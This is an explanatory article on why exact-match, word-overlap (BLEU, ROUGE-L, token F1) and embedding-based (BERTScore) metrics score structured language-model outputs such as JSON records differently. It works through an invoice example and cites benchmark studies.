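# Why word-overlap and embedding-based metrics disagree about structured outputs, and what that means for judging language models

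## What is a structured output, and how is it scored against a reference answer?

A *structured output* is text that a language model writes in a fixed format that another program can read, such as a JSON record, a table, a list of labelled facts, a database query in SQL, or computer code. Developers who want to know which model does this best give several models the same test and automatically compare each output with a reference answer, which the makers of the test regard as correct. Different methods of comparison can rank the same models differently. Why the rankings differ, and which of them a developer should trust, depends on what counts as a correct structured output.

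Most of the research concerns JSON, a text format for exchanging data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs and an array as an ordered sequence of values. Objects and arrays can be nested inside one another to many levels. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats such a record as a tree, with objects and arrays at the branching points and single strings, numbers and true/false values at the ends. A *leaf value* is a single value at the end of a path through the tree. If an invoice record has an array called items, the price on the first line is the leaf value at items.0.price, because positions are counted from zero.

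### Why a wrong value costs more here

Google's developer guide *Structured outputs* lists the typical uses: extracting names and dates from text, sorting text into categories, and preparing inputs for other software. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) adds filling databases and passing one AI agent's output to the next as input. In all of these cases, software may act on the output before a person reads it.

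*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a small language model that had to book a 30-minute meeting. It returned a calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept that entry and block out three hours. The stakes are higher in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), which tests models on orders that a restaurant's system could carry out and charge for. One customer ruled out dairy and then asked for cheese sauce on the fries. The right answer was to reject the order on safety grounds, but Qwen3-30B-A3B returned a well-formed, accepted order for fries with cheese sauce.

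Errors of scale do similar damage. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) used language models to extract the layer structure of lasers and found widths such as 3.8 coming out as 0.38, probably because the model had confused nanometres with ångströms. A simulation program would compute with such a number, whereas a reader who knows lasers would stop at it in prose.

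### Parsing, schema validity and correct values

A *schema* is a formal description of the fields an output must have and the type of each. A schema for invoices might require a vendor and a country as strings and a total as a number. Developers usually write schemas for JSON in a notation called JSON Schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the internet's standards body, describes a schema as a list of rules that determine which JSON documents belong to a set.

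A score for a structured output may therefore measure whether the output parses (a program can read it as JSON), whether it fits the schema, or whether its values are right. An output with a missing bracket does not parse. An invoice record without a required total parses but breaks the schema. A record with the wrong total passes both checks. An output has *schema validity* if it parses and satisfies the schema, whatever its values.

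Companies that sell access to models now offer features that largely ensure outputs have the right form. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes an older JSON mode, which ensures that the output parses, and a newer feature that also makes it fit the developer's schema. Anthropic explains in its own *Structured outputs* that it uses constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, as the model writes, every next token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break the schema. The form can still be wrong if a model refuses a request or reaches its length limit partway through a record. These features also don't guarantee correct values. OpenAI warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google tells developers to check values in their own application.

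Improving these features could not close that gap, because under the draft by Dusseault and colleagues, a validator must reach its result from the schema and the input alone. It has no access to the invoice, so it cannot check whether the total is right. A schema can catch some wrong numbers by setting a minimum and a maximum, and the laser team used numeric ranges this way. But a plausible wrong number passes any range that a sensible developer would set.

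Validity does not measure correctness, and the gap between the two can be wide. Li ran four openly available models on 300 restaurant orders, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, always produced valid output, but got 83.0% of the orders exactly right with the prompt alone and 81.3% with enforcement. Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, was also always valid under enforcement but got only 2.0% of the orders right. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting records from PDF documents. In one of its five subject areas, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Some of the shortfall in studies like these comes from strict scoring, which can count a correct value in unexpected wording as an error, so the true gap is probably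 somewhat narrower. Newer models may also do better.

It helps to record each check separately, because one output can fail more than one of them. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) discusses outputs in which the model both wrapped its JSON in formatting marks and exceeded a length limit inside the record. A common practice is to strip the wrapping, validate what remains and record only that result, which leaves the wrapping error out of the log. Counting the stripping as a repair makes the output look fixed even though it still exceeds the length limit.

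### The reference answer and the running example

To check the values in an output, a benchmark (a standard test set) compares them with a *reference answer*, which it treats as correct. Good reference answers take a lot of work. Ferguson and colleagues had people write them for 35 documents, which took 67.9 hours, 56.1 of them on just seven financial filings. A reference answer is also somebody's reading of the source document, so it can be wrong. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) used human authors and a language model as reviewer, and estimated from samples that about 3% of their text records still contained an error.

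Suppose that a model has to extract three facts from an invoice, and that the reference answer is this record:

`{"vendor":"Acme Ltd","country":"United States","total":1250}`

It has three leaf values. One model returns output A:

`{"country":"USA","total":1250,"vendor":"Acme Limited"}`

Another returns output B:

`{"vendor":"Acme Ltd","country":"United States","total":1520}`

An accountant would accept A and reject B. Output A lists the fields in a different order, but JSON objects are unordered. "USA" and "United States" are the same country, and "Ltd" is the usual abbreviation of "Limited". Output A is therefore a *harmless variant*, which differs from the reference in form but is equally correct. Output B matches the reference exactly except that two digits of the total are swapped, so anyone who pays from it overpays by 270. Its total is a *wrong value*, which is incorrect however close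 it looks to the reference. Both outputs parse and fit a schema that asks for two strings and a number, so schema validity cannot distinguish them.

The accountant applies a different standard to each field, as Ferguson and colleagues recommend. A name may vary in wording if it means the same company, while an amount may differ by a rounding error at most. How harmless a variant is depends on the program that receives it. If the payment software looks vendors up by their exact name, "Acme Limited" may not match any record. Somebody would have to correct that by hand, but B's error would go through unnoticed.

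The automatic metrics compare an output with the reference and do not take the invoice as input. *Exact match* scores an output, or a single leaf value, 1 if it is identical to the reference after stated normalisation (such as ignoring case) and 0 otherwise. A *word-overlap metric*, such as token F1, BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that the output and the reference share. An *embedding-based metric*, such as BERTScore or the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, uses a neural network to turn both texts into vectors and compares the vectors. Exact match and the word-overlap metrics both compare the written form, and together they make up the *surface-overlap metrics*.

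### From scores to a ranking

To rank models, a benchmark's makers score every output with one metric, average each model's scores over the test set, and sort the models by their averages. In their comparison of 21 models, Singh and colleagues weight a record with a medium schema twice as much as one with an easy schema, and a record with a hard schema three times as much. They also set an output's value scores to zero if it fails to parse or breaks the schema.

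Under that last rule, value accuracy also depends on whether the output is valid. On the benchmark's text records, GPT-OSS-20B had a *value accuracy* (the share of the reference's leaf values that the output matches exactly) of 0.693, against 0.825 for GPT-5.4. But only 85.8% of the smaller model's outputs were valid, against 99.9% for GPT-5.4. Dividing value accuracy by validity gives the accuracy on valid outputs alone, which is roughly 0.81 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Most of the gap in value accuracy therefore came from invalid outputs, which might matter little to a developer whose software enforces the schema but would matter a great deal otherwise.

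A *rank reversal* occurs when two metrics put the same two models in opposite order on the same outputs. The same benchmark has one at the top of its text results, where GLM-4.7 beats GPT-5.4 on value accuracy, 0.830 to 0.825, but loses on average token F1, 0.884 to 0.887. Differences this small might not hold on a new sample of questions, but they are enough to change which model ranks first. A model that does well on text and badly on scanned documents is not an example of rank reversal, because the outputs have changed and the metric has not.

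Reversals concern pairs. To compare two whole orderings, researchers use a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the orderings agree: 1 means that they are identical and −1 that one is the other upside down. The most common version is Spearman's rho. When no two models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one metric and its rank on the other. The scores below, for four invented models, show the calculation.

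| Model | Value accuracy | Rank | Embedding-based score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.82 | 1 | 0.90 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Birch | 0.79 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 0.74 | 3 | 0.91 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elm | 0.66 | 4 | 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n = 4 the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60, so rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4, a weak agreement. If the embedding-based metric had reversed the order completely, the squared differences would have added up to 20 and rho would have been −1.

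Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and two of these are rank reversals here (Ash with Birch, and Ash with Cedar), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

Both statistics use only the order of the models, so a reversal counts the same whether the two models' scores differ by a thousandth of a point or by a wide margin. They also give no special weight to the top of the list. If two metrics ranked 21 models identically except for swapping first and second place, rho would be 0.999, but a developer looking for the best model would get a different answer from each metric.

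## How do exact match and word-overlap metrics score a structured output?

The strictest surface-overlap metric is whole-object exact match, which requires the entire record to equal the reference. A sensible scoring program parses the output and the reference and compares the resulting objects, because comparing raw text would penalise output A just for the order of its fields. Even after parsing, both Acme outputs score 0, A because its wording differs from the reference and B because its total does.

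Exact match on whole records gets harsher as the records get longer. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) filled in US government forms with invented data and asked models to extract the values. The median form had 11 fields. Working from images, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields exactly right but only 82.8% of the forms entirely right. If a model reads each field correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets an 11-field form entirely right about 80% of the time (0.98 to the power of 11), which is close to Gemini's result. GPT-4o got 94.8% of the fields and 64.3% of the forms right, so it trailed Gemini by 3.2 points on fields and 18.5 points on forms.

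Value accuracy gives credit for the parts that match. To compute it, a program first flattens the record into a list of paths, each with one leaf value. Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *AgenticIE*, do this for declarations of performance, in which makers of building products certify properties such as fire resistance. In one German example, the field for watertightness (Wasserdichtheit) contains a level (Stufe) of W3 and a duration (Dauer) of 12 hours. Flattening turns these into two entries, Wasserdichtheit/Stufe and Wasserdichtheit/Dauer, and the program compares each with whatever the output has at the same path. In general,

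$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{norm}(\hat v_p) = \text{norm}(v_p)\right]$$

where P is the set of paths in the reference, v with a hat is the output's value at a path, v is the reference value, and norm is the normalisation. The bracket counts 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they are not.

Output A is correct, but only its total exactly matches the reference, so its value accuracy is 1/3. Output B scores 2/3 because its vendor and country match, even though it would cause an overpayment.

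### What counts as identical

Two teams that both report exact match may have computed different things, because each chose how to normalise the values before comparing them. *Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tests the extraction of brands, colours, sizes and materials from product descriptions, and it only converts values to lower case and strips the surrounding spaces. Further rules could expand "Ltd" to "Limited" and convert country names to standard codes. With those two rules, output A would go from 1/3 to a perfect score without any change in the model.

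Each rule is a judgement about which differences matter, and some are debatable. Colakoglu and colleagues rewrite the German for "not applicable" as the German for "not stated", although an engineer might want to know which one a declaration contains. Dates and units are harder. A program can safely treat "28 February 2021" and "2021-02-28" as equal, but 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. A program that strips units to compare bare numbers would accept 3.8 ångströms for 3.8 nanometres, the same tenfold error that probably spoiled some of the laser records.

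The problem of exact match marking acceptable answers wrong is older than language models. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes an exact-match metric for names in machine translation. The scoring program removed accents, capitals and possessives and standardised numbers, although, according to a footnote, nobody had yet shown that lower-casing was the right step. Even then, human translators matched one another on only about 80% of names in translations from Romance languages and around 60% in those from Arabic and Chinese. A system as good as a professional translator would therefore have appeared to get between a fifth and two-fifths of the names wrong.

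Formatting differences can considerably lower a weak model's exact match score. Barzelay and colleagues also computed a measure that gives partial credit for near matches. Across all models, it averaged only 2.4 points higher than exact match, because most errors were complete misses. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B, the gap was 9.7 points, which they attribute to formatting.

Scoring programs also differ in how they treat values of the wrong type. If the schema asks for a number and the model returns the string "1250", a strict program gives 0, while a lenient one converts the string to a number and gives 1. *LLMStructBench* (2026) gives 0.2 when conversion would fix the mismatch.

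Flattened paths include each array item's position, so leaving out one item shifts all the items after it. Suppose an invoice has ten lines and a model leaves out the first. The program then compares the model's copy of the second line with the first line of the reference, and so on down the list. It may find no matches even though the model read nine of the ten lines correctly. Barzelay and colleagues avoid this by pairing each line in the output with the reference line it most resembles, whatever its position.

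A metric also needs a rule for missing and invented fields. Colakoglu and colleagues score a missing field 0 and ignore any field that the reference lacks, so a model can invent a discount without lowering its score. For nested values, they average only over the paths that appear in both records. An output containing only the correct Acme vendor would score 1/3 under the first kind of rule and 1 under the second. The paper separately reports how many of the expected fields a model found, but a reader who looks only at the value scores could miss the difference. *LLMStructBench* computes precision as well as recall, so an invented field lowers the score.

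The score also depends on the averaging method. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (2026) averages over the fields of each document and then over documents, which gives a short form the same weight as a long one. If one document has 3 values, all correct, and another has 30, half of them correct, the average over documents is 0.75, while pooling all 33 values gives 0.55.

### Parse failures and the choice of format

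Before scoring, Colakoglu and colleagues fix common faults in the output, such as formatting marks around the JSON. If a program still cannot parse it, they give the whole record zero on every metric, because leaving failed records out would inflate the averages. Under this rule, and a similar one from Singh and colleagues, a score depends on both finding the facts and writing valid JSON. To separate the two, Long, Nguyen and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, measure performance once for answers that obey the required format and once regardless of whether they do.

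The output format can greatly affect a model's score. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, LREC 2026) tested 13 openly available models on seven benchmarks. The tasks were slot filling, which means picking details such as a destination out of a user's request, and finding named entities, such as people and places, in a text. The models had to answer in JSON, XML or inline pairs of names and values, with standardised prompts and parsers. Depending on the model and dataset, the format changed F1 (a balance of precision and recall) by 2 to 46 points.

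The outputs change along with the scoring, so these swings are not a disagreement between metrics. A model asked for XML writes different text than it would in JSON, and a different parser then reads it. Some of the 46 points may come from facts the model missed in one format, and some from text the parser could not read. Either way, two published F1 scores for the same model are hard to compare unless both used the same format. Lepagnol and colleagues recommend trying the formats on a small sample for each pairing of model and dataset.

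*Lost in Formatting*, by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, found the same sensitivity in models fine-tuned (given further training) for extraction. Across more than 280 experiments, changing only the output format sometimes shifted F1 by over 40%, and no format was best everywhere. Most formats may still score about the same, with one or two far worse. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), four of five formats averaged between 90.8 and 91.9 on simple entities, while the fifth, a JSON format, averaged 53.9. The paper attributes such collapses to formats that require exact character positions, which language models calculate badly.

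The strongest models seem less sensitive to output format. *LitXBench* (2026), a test of extracting experiments from scientific papers, compared JSON with code for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. F1 differed by at most 0.04, which the paper calls insignificant. But the models could retry after a validation error, and they needed more attempts with JSON (2.0 to 3.6 on average) than with code (1.5 to 2.6). Retries probably hid some failures that a single-attempt test would have counted.

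### Token F1 and BLEU

Word-overlap metrics give partial credit inside a value. Token F1 splits the output's value and the reference value into words (tokens) and counts the words that they share. Precision is the shared words as a fraction of the output's words, recall is the shared words as a fraction of the reference's words, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For output A's vendor, "Acme Limited" and "Acme Ltd" share one word out of two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. "USA" shares no word with "United States" and scores 0, and the total scores 1, so the mean over the three fields is 0.5. Output B scores 1, 1 and 0, a mean of 0.67. Partial credit narrows the gap, but output A still scores lower even though it is the correct record.

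Token F1 also gives partial credit to answers that deserve none. If a prescription reads "5 mg twice daily" and the model returns "50 mg twice daily", three of the four words match, so the score is 0.75.

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002, in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, and the companion paper by Papineni and colleagues explains it in plain words. BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n, the precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The counts are clipped, meaning that a repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, "Acme Acme Acme" would have a perfect word precision against "Acme Ltd"; with clipping it has 1/3. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty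 that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c < r \end{cases}$$

Here p_n is the clipped n-gram precision, c is the length of the output, and r is the length of the reference.

Without punctuation, the Acme reference is the eight-word string "vendor Acme Ltd country United States total 1250". Output B differs only in the last word. Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 1/2, so its BLEU score is the fourth root of 1/2, or 0.84. Output A shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its three-word and four-word precisions are zero, which makes its BLEU score zero.

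A scores 0 partly because of the order of its fields. If the scoring program sorts every record's fields alphabetically, A's score rises to 0.38, but B's falls from 0.84 to 0.50, although its error is the same. Sorting moves B's wrong total from the end of the string to the middle. A wrong word at the end spoils one n-gram of each length, while a wrong word in the middle spoils up to four.

In a long record, one wrong word has little effect on BLEU, wherever it appears. Suppose one number in the middle of a 200-word record has a wrong digit. The output then fails to match the reference on 1 of 200 words, 2 of 199 two-word sequences, 3 of 198 three-word sequences and 4 of 197 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.987. The score is the same even if that number is the amount due and the error makes the record useless for payment.

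In *Querying Structured Data Through Natural Language Using Language Models*, Hontan, Bunea and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about travel times to hospitals, shops and pharmacies in northern Spain by writing database queries. On 100 questions in Basque, only 24% of its queries were identical to the reference, yet BLEU was 0.81. On 100 questions in French, the figures were 64% and 0.95. Much of each query is fixed wording, such as the names of the function and its parameters, which raises the BLEU score even if the query names the wrong town. Some mismatches are not real errors, because the paper's exact match also fails queries that list their parameters in a different order. Even so, BLEU makes the Basque results look much closer to the French ones than they are.

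Very short values cause the opposite problem. A two-word value has no sequences of three or four words, so without smoothing even a perfect copy of "Acme Ltd" scores 0 on BLEU. Colakoglu and colleagues use smoothing to avoid zeros, but correct values still appear to score below 1. For nested values in German documents with German prompts, they report an exact match score of 0.371 for GPT-4o and a BLEU score of 0.089. If every identical value scored 1 on BLEU, the average BLEU score could not be lower than the exact match score. Computing BLEU field by field therefore makes little sense for most records, and computing it over the whole record makes the score depend on field order.

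Machine translation researchers criticized BLEU long before anyone applied it to JSON. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

### ROUGE-L

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of metrics for automatic summaries, of which ROUGE-L is the one most used on structured outputs. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this list divided by the length of the reference (m words), and precision is the same length divided by the length of the output (n words). With equal weight on both,

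$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares only two in order and scores 0.5. Token F1 would give both 0.75 because it ignores word order.

ROUGE-L depends on word order, which matters in a sentence but not among the fields of a JSON object. Output A shares five words with the reference, but only three of them in the same order (country, total, 1250), so it scores 6/15, or 0.40. Sorting the fields raises its score to 0.67, while Output B scores 0.88 either way. The weighting of precision and recall also varies. Lin's original evaluations put all the weight on recall, so extra words didn't lower the score, whereas Colakoglu and colleagues weight the two equally.

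| Metric | Output A (correct) | Output B (wrong total) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-object exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Value accuracy | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Token F1, mean over fields | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| BLEU, fields as returned | 0 | 0.84 |
| BLEU, fields sorted | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L, fields as returned | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-L, fields sorted | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Edit similarity, mean over fields | 0.63 | 0.83 |

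### Edit distance and partial matching

The last row of the table compares characters. The Levenshtein distance L between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and dividing by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{L(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

In lower case, "acme ltd" needs four insertions to become "acme limited", which has 12 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. "1520" needs two substitutions to become "1250", so the wrong amount still scores 0.5.

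Many teams use looser versions, usually called fuzzy matching, because models tend to return more than the reference contains. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked outputs by hand in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often returned a phrase that contained the annotated one, or part of it. They concluded that strict matching was unsuitable for such models. Dwivedi and Soni give the example of a reference "Fiji" and an output "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", which is more complete and equally correct.

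Their remedy is the partial ratio. It slides the shorter string along the longer one, takes the best-matching stretch of the same length, and scores that:

$$\text{partial ratio}(s,t) = 100 \cdot \max_{t'}\left(1 - \frac{L(s,t')}{|s|}\right)$$

where s is the shorter string and t′ runs over every stretch of t as long as s. Any score of at least 80 counts as correct. "Fiji" scores 100 under this rule, but "10" against "100" scores 100 as well, since the shorter string sits entirely inside the longer one. An Acme total of 12500 would also get full marks, at ten times the real bill. Nor does a number have to contain the other to pass. "1350.00" differs from "1250.00" in one character out of seven, which gives 86.

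Switching from exact to partial matching on the same outputs raised F1 by 0.121 for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dwivedi and Soni describe 23.2% of the exact-match failures as semantically correct, and recommend fuzzy matching as standard. But they define a failure as semantically correct if it passes the fuzzy match, so the figure doesn't measure how often the fuzzy match is wrong. Such errors would matter for size, one of their four attributes, because a missing zero changes the value.

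Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst give better evidence in an earlier paper, *Problem Solved?* (2025). They checked 91 pairs of values that had failed exact match but passed a fuzzy match, and nearly all were correct (a precision of 0.984). All 37 that had passed a substring match were correct. So most of the credit that lenient matching gives is probably deserved, but 91 pairs are too few to show how often it accepts a rare, expensive error such as an extra zero.

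*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, also used a threshold of 80, counting an extracted value as a match if its similarity to an annotated one was above 80%. It used a language model as a second scorer, but its string comparison was the token set ratio, which ignores word order and repeated words. According to the documentation of RapidFuzz, a widely used string-matching library, its version returns 100 whenever one string's words are a subset of the other's. Under that rule, "the notes are subordinated" and "the notes are not subordinated" score 100. Contradictory sentences can also score high when neither contains all of the other's words. In the library's own example, two sentences that differ only in ending with "dog" or "cat" score 92.3.

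### The case for strictness

Colakoglu and colleagues report BLEU and ROUGE-L, but they regard exact match as essential for declaration numbers and product codes, where a single wrong character makes the value unusable. These fields follow rigid templates, and a model should copy them verbatim. Hontan and colleagues make a similar point about queries, where a small mistake in punctuation or order can break the result. Exact match also suits amounts of money once a program has standardised their format. The main criticism of exact match is that it penalises harmless variants, but this mostly doesn't apply in these cases because only one value is correct.

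The other argument for exact match is its low cost. Lin estimated that people would need over 3,000 hours to judge the summaries from a single evaluation campaign on a few simple questions. Papineni and colleagues wanted automatic metrics to be extremely cheap and replicable, and exact match is both. Anyone with the outputs, the reference answers and the normalisation rules gets the same number. Exact match is also easy to audit, because a person can read the pair of strings behind each zero, whereas a BLEU score of 0.84 does not identify a particular error.

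If the reference is right and the normalisation merges only true equivalents, exact match never gives credit to a wrong value, so value accuracy is a lower bound on the share of values that are correct. This is useful to a developer who needs to know that at least 95% of totals are right. It is much less useful for choosing between models, because the size of the underestimate depends on how each model words its answers. For example, output A scores 1/3 although all its values are correct, so it ranks below output B, whose 2/3 is its true accuracy.

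The reference can be wrong even for identifiers. In sample annotations printed by Colakoglu and colleagues, the declaration number of one insulation panel ends in 210228 in the English version and 210229 in the German one. The declaration is dated 28 February 2021, and 2021 had no 29 February, so the German reference is almost certainly wrong. An exact-match program would mark a model wrong for copying the number correctly from the German document. A fuzzy match with a threshold of 80 would accept either version, since 29 of the 30 characters agree, but it would accept a real misreading just as easily.

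## How do embedding-based metrics score a structured output, and what do they miss?

Neither exact match nor token F1 gives "USA" any credit against "United States". Researchers developed embedding-based metrics to credit such pairs. An *embedding* is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a piece of text. BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, learned to compute these vectors by guessing hidden words in a huge collection of text, so words that fit the same gaps, such as "car" and "automobile", ended up with similar vectors. "Monday" and "Tuesday" also fit the same gaps, and most of the trouble with scoring records comes from pairs like this, because the metric can give credit for a wrong value.

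To compare two vectors a and b, a program usually computes their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### BERTScore step by step

The best-known metric of this kind is *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). It splits the output and the reference into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. An encoder then gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". The encoder computes its vectors in layers, and BERTScore uses those from a middle layer because agreement with human judgement fell sharply in the last layers.

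Next comes the matching. For each token of the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the output, and the average of these best cosines is the recall. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction, from each output token to the reference. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j\, x_i \cdot \hat x_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i\, x_i \cdot \hat x_j$$

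where the x are the vectors of the reference's k tokens and the x with a hat are those of the output's m tokens. F1 combines P and R as it does in token F1.

Suppose the reference diagnosis in a medical record is "heart attack" and a model returns "infarction". A real encoder would give each token a vector of hundreds of numbers, but this example uses invented two-dimensional vectors: heart is (0.6, 0.8), attack is (0.8, 0.6) and infarction is (0.96, 0.28). The cosine of infarction with heart is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80, and with attack it is 0.936. Recall is the average of the two, 0.868. The output's only token matches attack best, so precision is 0.936. F1 is therefore 0.90, whereas token F1 would be 0.

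Real scores rarely go near zero, even for unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional last step, baseline rescaling. They made a million pairs of random sentences, averaged the BERTScore of the pairs to get a baseline b, and rescaled every score:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

If the baseline were 0.80, the 0.90 above would become 0.50. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change any rankings, because it applies the same formula to every score.

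### One vector for a whole text

The simpler method turns each text into a single vector and computes the cosine between the two vectors. Many encoders produce each text's vector by averaging its token vectors. The average of the invented vectors for "heart" and "attack" is (0.7, 0.7), and its cosine with the vector for "infarction" is 0.88.

Developers already use embedding-based metrics on JSON. *SLOT* (2025), a study of turning free text into records, scores content by using the sentence encoder SBERT to compare each value in the output with its counterpart in the reference. Averaging the similarities from output to reference and from reference to output gives a "soft" precision and recall, and the content score is their harmonic mean. A separate score covers the schema. Because the values are compared individually, a wrong value at least gets its own score before the averaging.

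### The case for embeddings

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. A metric that compares vectors can match "imported" with "foreign". In records, "USA" and "United States" should likewise have close vectors because they appear in similar sentences in the encoder's training text, so nobody has to write a rule for each country. Normalisation before exact match covers only the variants that somebody thought of in advance.

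There is good evidence for embedding-based metrics on free text. Zhang and colleagues compared metrics with human judgements of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. For single translations from German into English, Kendall's tau with the human scores was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. For translations from Czech, the figures were 0.404 and 0.233. BERTScore's advantage was smaller at picking the best system. Given 100 systems translating from German, it chose the same one as the human judges 82.4% of the time, against 80.3% for BLEU. For Czech, both metrics usually disagreed with the judges, matching their choice only 17.5% and 13.4% of the time. BERTScore is also fast enough to be practical. It scored 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card, about three times as long as BLEU took.

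Other studies found BERTScore more tolerant of harmless differences. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) reports that blanking out the word "a" in image captions cut BLEU by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%. In *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022), which studied automatic transcripts of people with speech impairments, BERTScore matched speech therapists' ratings of the errors more closely than word accuracy did, partly because it penalized contractions and differences in written form less. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that BERTScore barely changed when testers rewrote digits as words in data-to-text, the task of describing a table or record in sentences.

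### Wrong numbers and names

In extraction, a wrong value is often plausible and of the right type. Zhang and colleagues give examples of such errors in translation. They ranked 560 pairs of translation and reference from most to least similar, once by human scores and once by BERTScore. In one pair, the reference mentioned people's lack of German and the translation mentioned their lack of English. That pair ranked 558th by human scores but 131st by BERTScore. A translation with Tuesday in place of Monday ranked 413th by human scores and 135th by BERTScore. BERTScore also ranked some accurate translations too low. When a translation changed "about 5ft 11in tall" to "about 1,80 metres in size", which is the same height, the pair ranked 124th by human scores but 551st by BERTScore. BERTScore could therefore rate a model that wrote the wrong weekday in a record above one that converted the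 units correctly.

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) systematically tests how metrics handle differences in numbers. BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that report revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It gives 0.9639 to "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%", but 0.9764 to the same sentences with 4% and 40%, although the second pair differs by a factor of ten. The encoder splits 3.56 into three tokens (3, the point, and 56), which leaves more tokens without a good match, whereas 4 can be matched directly with 40.

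To see how general this is, the team took 9,227 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media and changed one number at a time, either at random or by rules such as moving a date or multiplying by ten. Among variants of the same sentence, BERTScore scored the one numerically closest to the original above the farthest in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based ones. Comparisons between different sentences were much less reliable. The pair with the smaller numerical change scored higher 67% of the time with random changes and 48% of the time, no better than chance, with rule-based ones. That test is somewhat unfair because it measures change in absolute terms, so moving 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger change than moving 1 to 5. But a benchmark averages over errors from different records, so a model's score may depend more on which sentences its errors fall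 in than on how bad they are.

For most records, even the 92% is irrelevant, because an amount due that is wrong by 10 is as unacceptable as one wrong by 1,000. The useful figure is how much lower a wrong number scores than a right one. That drop was 0.03 for errors of both 2% and 20%.

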